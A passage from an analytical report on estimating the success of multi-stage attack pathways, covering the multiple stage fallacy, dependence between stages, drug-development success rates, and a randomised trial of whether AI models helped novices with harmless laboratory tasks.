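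Adding a term for unmeasured ability wouldn't solve the problem, because records of this kind stop at the first failure. Suppose that 20% of groups pass stage one, 44% of those pass stage two and 57% of those pass stage three. The normal-threshold model gives these figures for a mixed population facing three equally hard stages, but identical groups would also produce them if each stage were easier than the last. No number of such records can distinguish the two explanations without further assumptions. A trial could distinguish them if every participant attempted every task, even after failing earlier ones, because it would show whether the same people do well throughout.

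## The case for estimating the whole pathway directly

When an analyst splits a pathway into stages, the dependence between stages is lost, and the analyst can restore it by estimating conditional rates or modelling ability. Some critics prefer to estimate the chance that an actor completes the whole pathway. That estimate already includes the dependence, so nobody has to work out how strong it is.

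### The multiple stage fallacy

The multiple stage fallacy, which Righetti warned reviewers about, got its name in an argument over an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints Silver's explanation that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the explanatory website Arbital, lists six stages, from an early free-for-all through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to an endgame, and a 50% chance at each gives a 1.6% chance of surviving them all.

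By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 74%. On Silver's figures it should have been 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used the example in his post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to argue that nobody should forecast this way.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities, or adjust too little for the earlier successes. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind less than watching him win them. Forecasters also forget that other routes to the outcome may make some of the listed stages unnecessary. And because people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

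A preference for middling probabilities can badly distort an estimate by itself. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a certain event at most a 35% chance if it has ten stages, and 12% if it has twenty. But avoiding extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high. If three stages each have a true rate of 1%, and an expert won't go below 5%, the product will be at least 125 times the true value (own calculation). The complaint is therefore strongest when the true conditional rates are high, as they might be for the few groups that overcome most of the barriers on a list like Mueller's twenty.

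Silver's mistake was more likely to keep the rate at 50% however many stages Trump had already won than to multiply unconditional rates, since a chance of "surviving each subsequent stage" sounds conditional. Unneeded stages explain little of the error. Arbital points out that the sixth stage never took place, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, but removing that stage raises the forecast only to 3.1%.

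Suppose Silver had thought Trump equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 86% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with a 14% chance. The chance of passing the first stage would still be 50%, but the chance of passing all six would be 20%. After four wins, the chance of passing the last two would be 74%, the same as the market's figure. With 80% and 20% instead of 86% and 14%, the initial chance of passing all six would be 13% (own calculation). *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later admission that 2% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A forecaster could have reached that range by multiplying stage probabilities that rose with each success.

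One failed forecast is weak evidence of how often the method fails, especially since Yudkowsky picked it because it had failed. Trump's nomination favours a 13% forecast over a 1.6% one by a factor of about eight (own calculation), but even 13% events sometimes happen.

### In defence of breaking estimates down

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, that is, that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had stated in a footnote to the estimate that each probability assumed success at the earlier steps. He had also tried to picture what those successes would imply. For example, if technology got far enough to simulate a brain, computers would probably be cheap, so cost was unlikely to be the obstacle. He put the chance of the main alternative, reviving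 the body itself, below 0.1%. He conceded that his first version had given failure for "other" reasons a 75% chance, which he had corrected in a later version.

Kaufman agreed that it is hard to update on a surprise that hasn't happened, and took this as a reason to trust such predictions less. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's estimate of roughly 3% that a person would get frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming popular, that would also improve most of the later odds. The reader doubted that anyone could make this adjustment for about thirty probabilities. In an attack pathway, the reason for an unlikely success would often be that the actor is unusually able.

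Kaufman's example of a case where splitting works is the conversion funnel, the series of steps between first seeing a product and buying it. Businesses estimate the share of people who complete each step and multiply the shares, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count the customers who reach each step, so it can measure the conditional rates instead of imagining them.

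Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of stages, by the chain rule. An estimate goes wrong when a listed stage isn't required or when a rate isn't properly conditional, and a critic ought to say which. For this reason, several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to calling the method a fallacy. That label lets a critic dismiss an estimate just by counting its stages.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, agrees that these estimates are too low but disputes the usual explanation. It argues that people overemphasize missing alternatives and underemphasize correlation between stages. A forecaster who has been wrong about three stages in a row should start to trust whoever got them right, even without understanding that person's reasons, but this is hard to do when only imagining the failures. The post also notes a lack of good evidence that the method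 gives low answers in practice.

The post's data are the probabilities that reviewers of a report on AI takeover gave to each stage of the argument. Reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give others a high probability, though the post warns against putting much weight on this. The pattern also shows disagreement between reviewers rather than dependence between events. It still affects the result if an analyst averages the reviewers' answers at each stage before multiplying. If one reviewer says 20% at each of three stages and another says 80%, the averages multiply to 12.5%, but the average of their two overall estimates is 26% (own calculation).

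Lists of alternatives can produce the opposite error. An analyst who lists thirty routes to an attack and gives each 2%, reluctant to go lower, will get 60% by adding them or 45% by treating them as independent. If the same few actors could manage every route, the true figure would be 2% (own calculation). Estimating the whole pathway directly avoids both errors, but only if the direct estimate is sound. Allison's estimate for nuclear terrorism, for instance, included no working for critics to check.

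### Whole attempts by AI agents

Measurement is a better basis for a direct estimate than judgement. Researchers can follow the same people through every stage, or count how many recorded attempts succeeded. With AI agents, they can measure the success rates of individual stages and of whole attempts on the same tasks, then compare the results.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of estimating an agent's success rate on ten multi-step tasks involving code, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish. They also ran each stage 100 times, starting from the work of runs that had passed the previous stage, and multiplied the stage success rates. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every listed stage in order, the start-to-finish rate fell outside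 the 97.5% interval around the product for only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the products were too low.

Shared ability can't explain those seven failures, because the stage rates were conditional and each task's estimates described one AI system rather than a mixed population. The agents reached the answer without passing the listed stages in order. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where each step depended on the last, so the problem would probably be worse for tasks with more independent steps, such as fixing several faults in a program. These failures count against the LessWrong post's view that missing alternatives matter little. They also matter for attack pathways, since an attacker wants the outcome and has no reason to follow the analyst's list of stages.

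### Drug development

Drug companies test a new drug in three phases before regulators decide whether to approve it, and they have done this thousands of times. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015 to trace development programmes, each for one drug and one disease. Of the industry-sponsored programmes that entered phase 1, 13.8% ended in approval. Multiplying the success rates of the separate phases gave 6.9%, half the actual rate.

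This looks like the cost of assuming independence, but it isn't. A drug normally enters phase 3 only after passing phase 2, so the phase rates are already conditional. Wong and colleagues say that the two methods should agree if no transitions between phases are missing. The whole gap therefore comes from incomplete data, and none of it from dependence. (In *Corrigendum* (2018), they corrected several of the printed phase rates but neither overall figure.)

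Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1, 60 reach phase 2, 30 reach phase 3 and 15 win approval. If the phase 2 records are missing for 10 of the 30 drugs that reached phase 3, an analyst who uses only recorded transitions counts 50 of 100 drugs passing phase 1, 20 of 50 passing phase 2 and 15 of 30 passing phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives an approval rate of 10%, although 15% of the drugs won approval (own calculation). Wong and colleagues avoid this error by inferring that a drug seen in phases 1 and 3 also passed phase 2.

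Incomplete data can also make the product of stage success rates too high. In *Part 1*, a later article on cancer drugs, Wong, Siah and Lo report success rates of 65.0%, 38.0% and 24.1% for the three phases. These multiply to 6.0% (own calculation), but only 3.3% of programmes went from phase 1 to approval. Wong, Siah and Lo attribute the mismatch to how they treat missing outcomes.

The direct method can underestimate the success rate when some programmes are unfinished. Suppose 50 of 100 drugs pass phase 1 and 10 of those are still in phase 2. Of the other 40, 20 pass phase 2, and 10 of those win approval. Multiplying the rates for finished phases gives 12.5%. Leaving out the unfinished programmes gives 10 out of 90, or 11.1% (own calculation). The second figure is lower because it excludes ten drugs that had already passed phase 1.

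Selection happens in drug development. Cancer drugs made up 42% of the programmes, but 3.4% of them won approval, compared with 20.9% of the rest, so they made up only about 11% of approvals (own calculation). *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* models this selection by letting earlier decisions change the mix of drugs that enter a later phase. The data can't show how wrong a product of marginal rates would be, because companies don't normally run phase 3 trials on drugs that failed phase 1. But they do show that someone with complete records of the same programmes from start to finish can estimate the overall success rate without a theory of how the stages depend on each other.

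### How many attempts a direct estimate needs

Few attackers would leave records as good as those of drug companies. Even in medicine, sponsors tended to report successful trials and not failed ones until US law required them to register every trial. Attackers don't register their attempts in advance, and those who give up early usually leave no trace, so the success rate may be much higher among known plots than among all attempts.

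An experiment avoids this problem but needs a very large sample if success is rare. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n when n attempts produce no successes. After 128 such attempts, the limit is 2.3%. Showing that a success rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 complete attempts without a success.

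An estimate based on only a few successes is also imprecise. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* followed 113 drug combinations from early trials onwards. An estimated 39.8% would get past phase 1, give or take nine percentage points, and an estimated 12.4% would win approval. The interval for approval ran from 0 to 25.5% because only two combinations had been approved.

Stage tests appear to need far fewer attempts than tests of the whole pathway for the same precision, but that precision is of little use if they measure marginal rates. If three stages each have a 10% success rate, 100 tests at each stage would typically give a product within about 50% of the true rate of 0.1%. Matching that precision with complete attempts would take about 3,400 of them (own calculation).

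*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) examines a real case in which an AI agent failed all ten tests at each of four stages. If the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in a real attempt than in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the attempt, then those forty failures put its chance of completing a single run below about 1 in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. Forty failed complete runs would only put it below 8.8% (own calculation from the paper's figures). Nearly all of the apparent certainty comes from the assumption about real attempts. If a single hidden cause decided success at all four stages, the forty stage tests would be no more informative than forty complete runs.

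The forty failures also don't show what happens when an attacker can retry. To keep the chance of completion below 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues would allow 169 tries at individual stages if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress. Testing a whole campaign directly, with retries, would measure their effect without assuming how much progress each failure loses.

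Højmark and colleagues started each stage from the point that successful runs reached, which is a useful compromise. Statisticians call the general idea multilevel splitting. It works well for software because a researcher can copy an agent that has passed stage one and run it a hundred times at stage two. Human volunteers can't be copied, so if 10 of 100 pass stage one, only 10 are left for stage two, and getting more means recruiting another large group.

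### Choosing a safeguard

An overall success rate also does little to help someone decide where to put a safeguard. Mythos Preview's successes in the simulated network attack show that such an attack is feasible, but they don't show which step a defender should make harder.

Recording where each attempt ended would help, but the record can mislead if taken at face value. In the earlier example of 100 strong and 900 weak actors, stage one stops 905 of the 1,000. Without it, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 12.6 to about 27, because nearly all of the weak actors stopped there would have failed at stage two or three (own calculation). From the record alone, an official might instead conclude that stage one is by far the most valuable barrier and that without it there would be more than ten times as many successful attacks.

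## How strongly success goes together across stages

Righetti had to judge how strongly success at one stage correlates with success at the others, and Mueller argued that the correlation wouldn't matter. Researchers can measure the correlation by having the same people attempt several stages, even after failing one. The research nonprofit Active Site came close to doing this in the summer of 2025, in a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work.

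### The trial and its plan

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Active Site paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five harmless laboratory tasks. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was the share of participants who passed all three tasks in the core sequence (tasks 2, 3 and 4).

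Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) passed the whole sequence, as did five of the 76 controls (6.6%). AI users were 0.79 times as likely as controls to pass, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI either cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had to guess the outcome in order to choose a sample size. For the controls, they assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% at the three core tasks. Multiplying these gives 13.0%. But they also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between passing task 2 and passing task 4. If two tasks have success rates p2 and p4 and the correlation between passing them is r, then

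P(both) = p2 × p4 + r × √(p2 × (1 − p2) × p4 × (1 − p4))

With the planned figures, a single assumed correlation raises the chance of passing both tasks 2 and 4 from 22.3% to 32.1%. Multiplying by 58.5% for task 3 gives an expected completion rate of 18.8%, the figure Hong and colleagues published (own calculation). This is 44% higher than the rate without the correlation. The same steps give 39.4% for the AI users, slightly below the published 40.4%, which came from a simulation.

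Participants had to succeed at task 2 before they could start task 4, which is a clear reason to link the two. Applied strictly, this rule implies more dependence than Hong and colleagues assumed. If 42% of all participants pass task 4 and every one of those had passed task 2, the correlation is 0.80 and the expected completion rate is 24.6% (own calculation). Task 3 had no such link to the other two, and the 18.8% figure requires it to be independent of them.

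### Nine joint successes

The table gives the results for the core tasks. The counts for each task were calculated for this report from the percentages and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed task 2 | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Passed task 3 | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Passed task 4 | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Passed all three | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

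Tasks 2 and 4 are a poor test of shared ability, because participants had to pass task 2 before attempting task 4, and that rule would link the results even if every result were due to luck. Tasks 3 and 4 are a better test, since participants could work on task 3 whether or not they had passed task 2. Under the rule, the nine people who passed all three core tasks are the only ones who passed both task 3 and task 4. If Active Site made any exceptions, the number who passed both could be higher than nine, but not lower.

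Nine people passed both task 3 and task 4, whereas about 3.8 would be expected if success at the two tasks were independent. Under independence, about 14/76 of the nine controls who passed task 4 would also have passed task 3, which is 1.7 people. The same calculation gives 2.2 for the AI users. If the tasks were independent, nine or more joint successes would occur in about one such trial in 230 (own calculation).

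Of the 26 people who passed task 3, 35% also passed task 4, compared with 11% of the 127 who didn't pass task 3. The correlation between the two results is about 0.25, which corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.45 in the normal-threshold model. This is good evidence that the results are dependent, but there were too few successes to estimate the strength of the dependence well. The 95% interval for the latent correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.7 (own calculation). For three stages with a 20% success rate each, a latent correlation in that range would make the naive product between about 2 and 10 times too low.

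Correlations between pass-or-fail results can also be hard to interpret. On a strict reading of the rule, everyone who passed task 4 had passed task 2, so the two tasks were as closely linked as their success rates allowed. Yet the correlation between them was only 0.33 among the controls and 0.32 among the AI users (own calculation), so an analyst who didn't know the rule might call the link moderate.

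### Why the same people passed

Attendance, the simplest explanation, accounts for only about a tenth of the excess in participants who passed both task 3 and task 4 (own calculation). Twenty-five participants left early or missed more than four sessions. None of them passed task 3 and only one passed task 4, so they add to the number who failed both. Without them, about 4.4 participants would be expected to pass both tasks if the results were independent, but nine did. Under independence, nine or more would pass both about 1% of the time.

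The rule about task 2 could explain more, because people who failed task 2 never got to try task 4. If they were also bad at task 3, the rule would make success on tasks 3 and 4 go together. In the most extreme case, all 26 people who passed task 3 had also passed task 2. Then, even if tasks 3 and 4 were independent among the people who had passed task 2, about 6.2 people would be expected to pass both, and nine or more would do so about one time in ten. But tasks 2 and 3 would then be strongly linked, because independence predicts that only 16 of the 26 would have passed task 2 (own calculation). So the rule may have spread dependence from one pair of tasks to another, but it couldn't have linked task 3 to the others by itself.

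The time limit may also affect how strongly success goes together. Everyone had the same eight weeks and could work on several tasks in parallel. Finishing task 2 quickly left more time for tasks 3 and 4, which would tend to make success at those two go together, but spending most of the eight weeks on task 3 left less time for task 4, which would have the opposite effect. The published totals don't separate these effects.

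Hong and colleagues found further evidence of lasting differences between people by comparing statistical models of all five tasks. The simpler models assumed that everyone in the same arm had the same chance of success at a given task. The others added a skill term for each participant, which raises or lowers that person's chances at every task. Hong and colleagues estimated how well each model would predict results it hadn't seen by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. A score closer to zero is better.

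The best model with a skill term scored −309.0, against −362.7 for the best model without one. Over 765 results (five for each of 153 people), these scores mean that the first model typically gave the actual result a probability of 67% and the second 62%. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the scores were −269.7 and −305.9, so the advantage per result was about a fifth smaller than for the full group (own calculation). Besides skill, the term picks up anything else that makes one person's results alike, including effort and the rule linking tasks 2 and 4.

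Active Site gave 127 participants a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns, and higher scores predicted success on task 2. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of passing (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). Previous biology experience made almost no difference, perhaps because few participants had much.

Hong and colleagues ran these analyses only for task 2, because too few people passed the later tasks, so the analyses don't show that reasoning helped at several tasks. Even if it did, reasoning alone probably couldn't explain the nine joint successes. If reasoning multiplied the odds by 1.91 at both task 3 and task 4, and nothing else linked the two tasks, about five people would be expected to pass both, compared with 3.8 if the tasks were independent (own calculation). An analyst who sorted would-be attackers by a reasoning score and multiplied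 stage success rates within each group might still miss most of the dependence between stages.

None of the traits that Hong and colleagues tested clearly changed how much AI helped, but the trial was too small to settle whether AI helps able people more. The interval for reasoning is wide enough that AI's effect on the odds of passing task 2 could be more than twice as large, or less than half as large, for someone who scores one standard deviation higher on reasoning.

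### Two large errors in opposite directions

Defenders of the naive product argue that mistakes in the stage rates matter more than dependence. We can compare the two effects in the trial because Hong and colleagues wrote down their expected rates in advance. The table shows this comparison for the controls. The 18.8% and 6.6% are published figures, and the rest are our own calculations.

| Calculation | Share passing all three core tasks |
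|---|---|
| Planned rates, multiplied | 13.0% |
| Planned rates, with the assumed correlation | 18.8% |
| Actual rates, multiplied | 1.2% |
| Actual result | 6.6% |

The planned rate for task 2 was almost exactly right, but those for tasks 3 and 4 were each more than three times too high. Correcting the rates lowers the estimate from 13.0% to 1.2%, a factor of about eleven. Accounting for dependence then raises it to 6.6%, a factor of about five. On this evidence, the defenders are right that the stage rates were the bigger problem.

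That doesn't justify ignoring dependence, because the two errors partly cancelled and correcting only one would have made the estimate worse. The planned product was about twice the actual result, and the figure with the assumed correlation was about three times as high as the actual result. Multiplying the true rates for every task would have given less than a fifth of the actual result. Better stage data can therefore make an estimate less accurate if the analyst still assumes independence.

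The factor of five is based on five people. If the task rates were exactly right, the 95% interval for the share passing all three tasks would put the factor between about 2 and 12. The trial's rule that participants had to pass task 2 before task 4 contributes a factor of 1.8, and the link between tasks 3 and 4 contributes a factor of 3.0. Among the AI users, the wrong rates lowered the product by a factor of 16, while dependence raised it by a factor of only 2.7 (own calculation).

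In a summary for general readers, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of passing all three tasks as "a product of the probability of success for each task". By the chain rule, this is correct if each probability is conditional on passing the earlier tasks. But the summary gives success rates among all participants, which for the controls are 55%, 18% and 12%. A reader could easily multiply these, which assumes the tasks are independent, and get 1.2% instead of the correct joint rate of 6.6% given on the same page.

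Direct forecasts of the joint result were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records) to predict the share of participants who would pass all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for controls and 27% for AI users.

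The superforecasters did best, with medians of about 8% and 16%, and the virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%. For the controls, the superforecasters' median was much closer to the actual result than the estimate from the planned stage rates, even with the correlation included. This is some evidence for estimating the whole pathway directly, but it comes from only one trial, and the virologists' direct forecasts were worse than the planners' figure.

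### Multiplying the effect of AI

Stage-wise studies of AI often report uplift at each task, but multiplying these ratios can also give the wrong overall uplift. In the trial, AI users were 1.25 times as likely as controls to pass task 2, 0.85 times as likely to pass task 3 and 1.54 times as likely to pass task 4. The product is 1.62 (own calculation), which suggests that AI raises the chance of passing everything by more than half, but AI users passed everything 0.79 times as often as controls.

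The two figures point in opposite directions, but both are very uncertain. The 95% intervals for the three tasks are 0.97 to 1.62, 0.42 to 1.69 and 0.72 to 3.29. Even if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, the interval for their product is about 0.56 to 4.7, which includes the observed ratio of 0.79. The interval for the observed ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the product of 1.62. If two fewer controls and one more AI user had passed all three tasks, the observed ratio would have been 1.64 (own calculation).

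The product also counts AI's help with task 2 twice. Participants who passed task 2 could go on to try task 4, so any help with task 2 already raises the share of all participants who pass task 4. Multiplying only the ratios for tasks 3 and 4 gives 1.30. The remaining difference arises because joint successes were 3.0 times as common as independence predicts among the controls and 1.8 times as common among the AI users (own calculation). The controls had only five joint successes and the AI users four, so that contrast could easily be due to chance.

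In Hong and colleagues' preferred model, which includes the skill term and pools information across tasks, the estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They fitted this model after seeing the results. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but the interval includes everything from a moderate drop in success to more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than controls had completed the step. These 21 leads are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because the same people account for all 22 comparisons and anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards every earlier one. A few extra able or persistent people in the AI arm could put it ahead at nearly every step.

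Detecting a true ratio of 1.62 would take a much larger trial. If 6.6% of controls pass everything, the trial would need roughly 600 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used (own calculation).

### How far the result carries over

Dependence between stages was probably weaker in the trial than it would be among attackers, because the participants varied less in ability. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, compared with 100 for the general population, and their scores were less spread out. A group that mixed novices with trained biologists would vary much more.

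Paying participants also kept them attending. About 84% came to nearly every session over the eight weeks, whereas Righetti expected only about a third of would-be attackers who try for a month to continue to three months. If persistence helps at every stage, the payments removed much of its effect from the trial.

Other features of the trial could have made dependence between stages stronger than in a real attack. All the core tasks were laboratory work, done in one building within one summer. An attack also includes stages such as getting money and avoiding the police, and someone who is careful in the laboratory may not be good at those. Active Site also supplied the equipment and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. The trial's latent correlation of 0.45 therefore wouldn't be a safe default for other pathways even if its interval were narrow.

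The way the researchers defined success matters too. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the pass mark for task 4 to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of one material. Fourteen AI users passed task 4 under the new mark, but only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress towards it (own calculation for the counts). At least four people therefore passed the task without reaching that milestone, just as some of the AI agents in Højmark and colleagues' experiments succeeded without passing a listed step.

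Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a larger problem with the record of task 3. Of the 77 AI users, 60 had asked for materials, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with asking for the right ones. Twelve people passed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to have a success rate of 21% (12 of 56). But many participants had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials. The notebooks showed that only 33 people had used the right ones in their last attempt, and that 29 of those had also used the right method. Counting only those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work is 41% (12 of 29).

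The revised record doubles the conditional success rate at the last step but leaves the overall result at 12 of 77. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right materials and method. If the people who chose correctly were also more skilled at manual work, the rate for everyone else would be lower.

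The mistakes often came from the AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, and that they handled badly written requests less well. The trial's success rates with AI are therefore out of date, and the dependence between stages among AI users may be too. The results for the controls, who had no AI, should be less out of date.

### Later studies

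No trial since the Active Site trial seems to have followed as many people through several laboratory tasks and published how many passed them all. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on that trial for evidence about laboratory work. For work done on a computer, the review cites a study with a very different result.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. This figure is an average across problems and doesn't show how often one person succeeded at all of them.

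The design makes joint success hard to measure. Most participants, 47 of 57, had a science or engineering background and typically did only one task each. The other ten did several tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it. Alternating is a good way to cancel out differences in ability when measuring AI's average effect, but it meant that nobody in that group completed the whole set with AI or without it. Their results therefore can't be used to measure how often someone would succeed at every task under either condition. They could be used to estimate whether the same people tended to do well at different tasks, after allowing for AI access, but with only ten people the estimate would be very imprecise.

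Repeating the Active Site trial would be more informative. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls for in-depth trials about every six months in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The first trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, and took a team of four more than a year, so Righetti considers finding staff a bigger obstacle than money. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast that 7% of AI users would pass all three core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. With about 77 AI users, those rates would mean only about five and eight joint successes (own calculation), so a repeat of the same size would again give only a rough estimate of dependence.

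## Whether AI help changes who reaches the later stages

In the Active Site trial, multiplying AI's effects on the separate tasks gave a higher figure than its effect on the whole sequence, perhaps only by chance. But a similar gap can appear in a trial of any size, because AI can change which actors reach the later stages. If AI helps more weak actors pass stage one, the success rate at stage two falls, even though the stage is no harder and no actor has become worse at it.

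### Three ways of helping a thousand actors

The earlier example had 100 strong actors with a 50% chance of success at each of three stages and 900 weak actors with a 5% chance at each. The table shows what happens when AI helps different actors. Each "stage uplifts multiplied" figure is the product of three ratios, one per stage, of the marginal success rate with AI to the rate without it (own calculation).

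| Who gains from AI | Pass stage one | Success rate at stage two | Success rate at stage three | Complete all three | Stage uplifts multiplied | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 29% | 46% | 12.6 | | |
| Weak actors, at stage one only (5% to 30%) | 320 | 12% | 34% | 13.2 | 3.4 | 1.04 |
| Weak actors, at every stage (5% to 15%) | 185 | 24% | 34% | 15.5 | 7.4 | 1.23 |
| Strong actors, at every stage (50% to 80%) | 125 | 53% | 77% | 51.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

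When AI helps weak actors at stage one only, 3.4 times as many actors pass that stage. But 270 of the 320 who pass are weak, and 95% of those fail at stage two. The extra 225 actors add about half a success in total. An analyst who measured the 3.4-fold rise and kept the old conditional success rates of 29% and 46% for the later stages would expect 42 successes instead of the correct 13.

The final number of successes would be the same if AI gave weak actors this help at stage three instead. A study that recruited new people for stage three would again find a 3.4-fold rise. But among the actors who reach stage three, the success rate would rise only from 46% to 48%, because nearly all of them are strong (own calculation).

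Tripling a weak actor's chance of success at every stage makes that actor 27 times as likely to finish, but the chance of finishing only rises from one in 8,000 to one in 296. Expected successes among the 900 weak actors rise from 0.1 to 3. The marginal success rate at each stage almost doubles, so multiplying the stage rates gives 7.4 expected successes.

If AI raised weak actors' chance of success at each stage to about 24%, they would supply half of all successes. At 50%, they would match the strong actors, and there would be 125 successes, ten times the original number. Multiplying the stage uplifts would instead give a factor of 146 (own calculation).

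When AI helps strong actors, the error goes the other way. The marginal success rate rises only from 9.5% to 12.5%, because just a tenth of the actors are strong. But strong actors account for 99% of the original successes, and each becomes 4.1 times as likely to finish (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6).

### When multiplying is exact

Suppose AI multiplies every actor's chance at stage j by the same factor kj, whatever the actor's ability t. The uplift at that stage is then

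E[kj × pj(t)] / E[pj(t)] = kj

and the end-to-end rate with AI is

E[k1 × p1(t) × … × kn × pn(t)] = k1 × … × kn × E[p1(t) × … × pn(t)]

Dividing the end-to-end success rate with AI by the rate without it leaves k1 × … × kn, the product of the stage uplifts. Because each factor is the same for every actor, the distribution of ability cancels out, and multiplying the uplifts is exact however strongly success at different stages is correlated. Each factor also cancels in Bayes' rule, so help at one stage doesn't change the mix of actors who pass it or the conditional success rates at later stages.

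The factors can differ between stages, but they can't raise anyone's chance of success above 100%, so an actor who already has a 50% chance can at most double it.

If the factor differs between actors, the end-to-end uplift depends on which actors gain. Let g(t) be the factor by which AI raises the chance that an actor of ability t passes one stage. The uplift at that stage is the average of g(t) among actors who would pass it without AI, and the end-to-end uplift is the average among those who would complete the whole pathway without AI. In the example, weak actors are 47% of those who pass stage one and 0.9% of those who finish. If AI makes weak actors six times as likely to pass stage one and doesn't help the others, the uplift at that stage is 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 6, or 3.4, but the end-to-end uplift is only 0.991 × 1 + 0.009 × 6, or 1.04 (own calculation).

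Actors who complete the whole pathway are, on average, more able than actors who pass any one stage. When AI helps at one stage, the uplift at that stage is therefore larger than the end-to-end uplift if g(t) falls with ability, and smaller if g(t) rises.

For help at several stages, a simple identity gives the correction. Let D be the true end-to-end rate divided by the naive product. Then

true uplift = product of stage uplifts × (D with AI / D without AI)

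Without AI, D is 14.7 in the example. When AI triples the weak actors' chances, D falls to 2.5, and 7.4 × 2.5 / 14.7 is 1.23 (own calculation). AI that makes actors more alike brings the naive product closer to the truth, so an analyst who compares the naive products with and without AI will overstate how much AI raised success.

Saying that AI helps everyone equally isn't enough to justify multiplying, because "equally" can mean several things. The table shows the results of applying three meanings to the same population at all three stages (own calculation).

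| Effect on every actor | Strong actors' new chance | Weak actors' new chance | Stage uplifts multiplied | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance multiplied by 1.5 | 75% | 7.5% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Odds doubled | 67% | 9.5% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Chance raised by 10 percentage points | 60% | 15% | 8.6 | 2.0 |

### A fading effect in school records

Sociologists met the same problem when they began to treat education as a series of stages. In 1980 Robert Mare estimated how family background affected six transitions, from finishing elementary school to entering graduate school, each time using only men who had made the previous transition. He used a 1973 survey of white American men born between 1907 and 1951. *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions*, by Hauser and Andrew, reprints and confirms his estimates. An extra year of father's schooling raised a son's odds of finishing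 elementary school by 13% and of going on from high school to college by 4%, but had almost no effect on finishing college or entering graduate school (own calculation from the coefficients).

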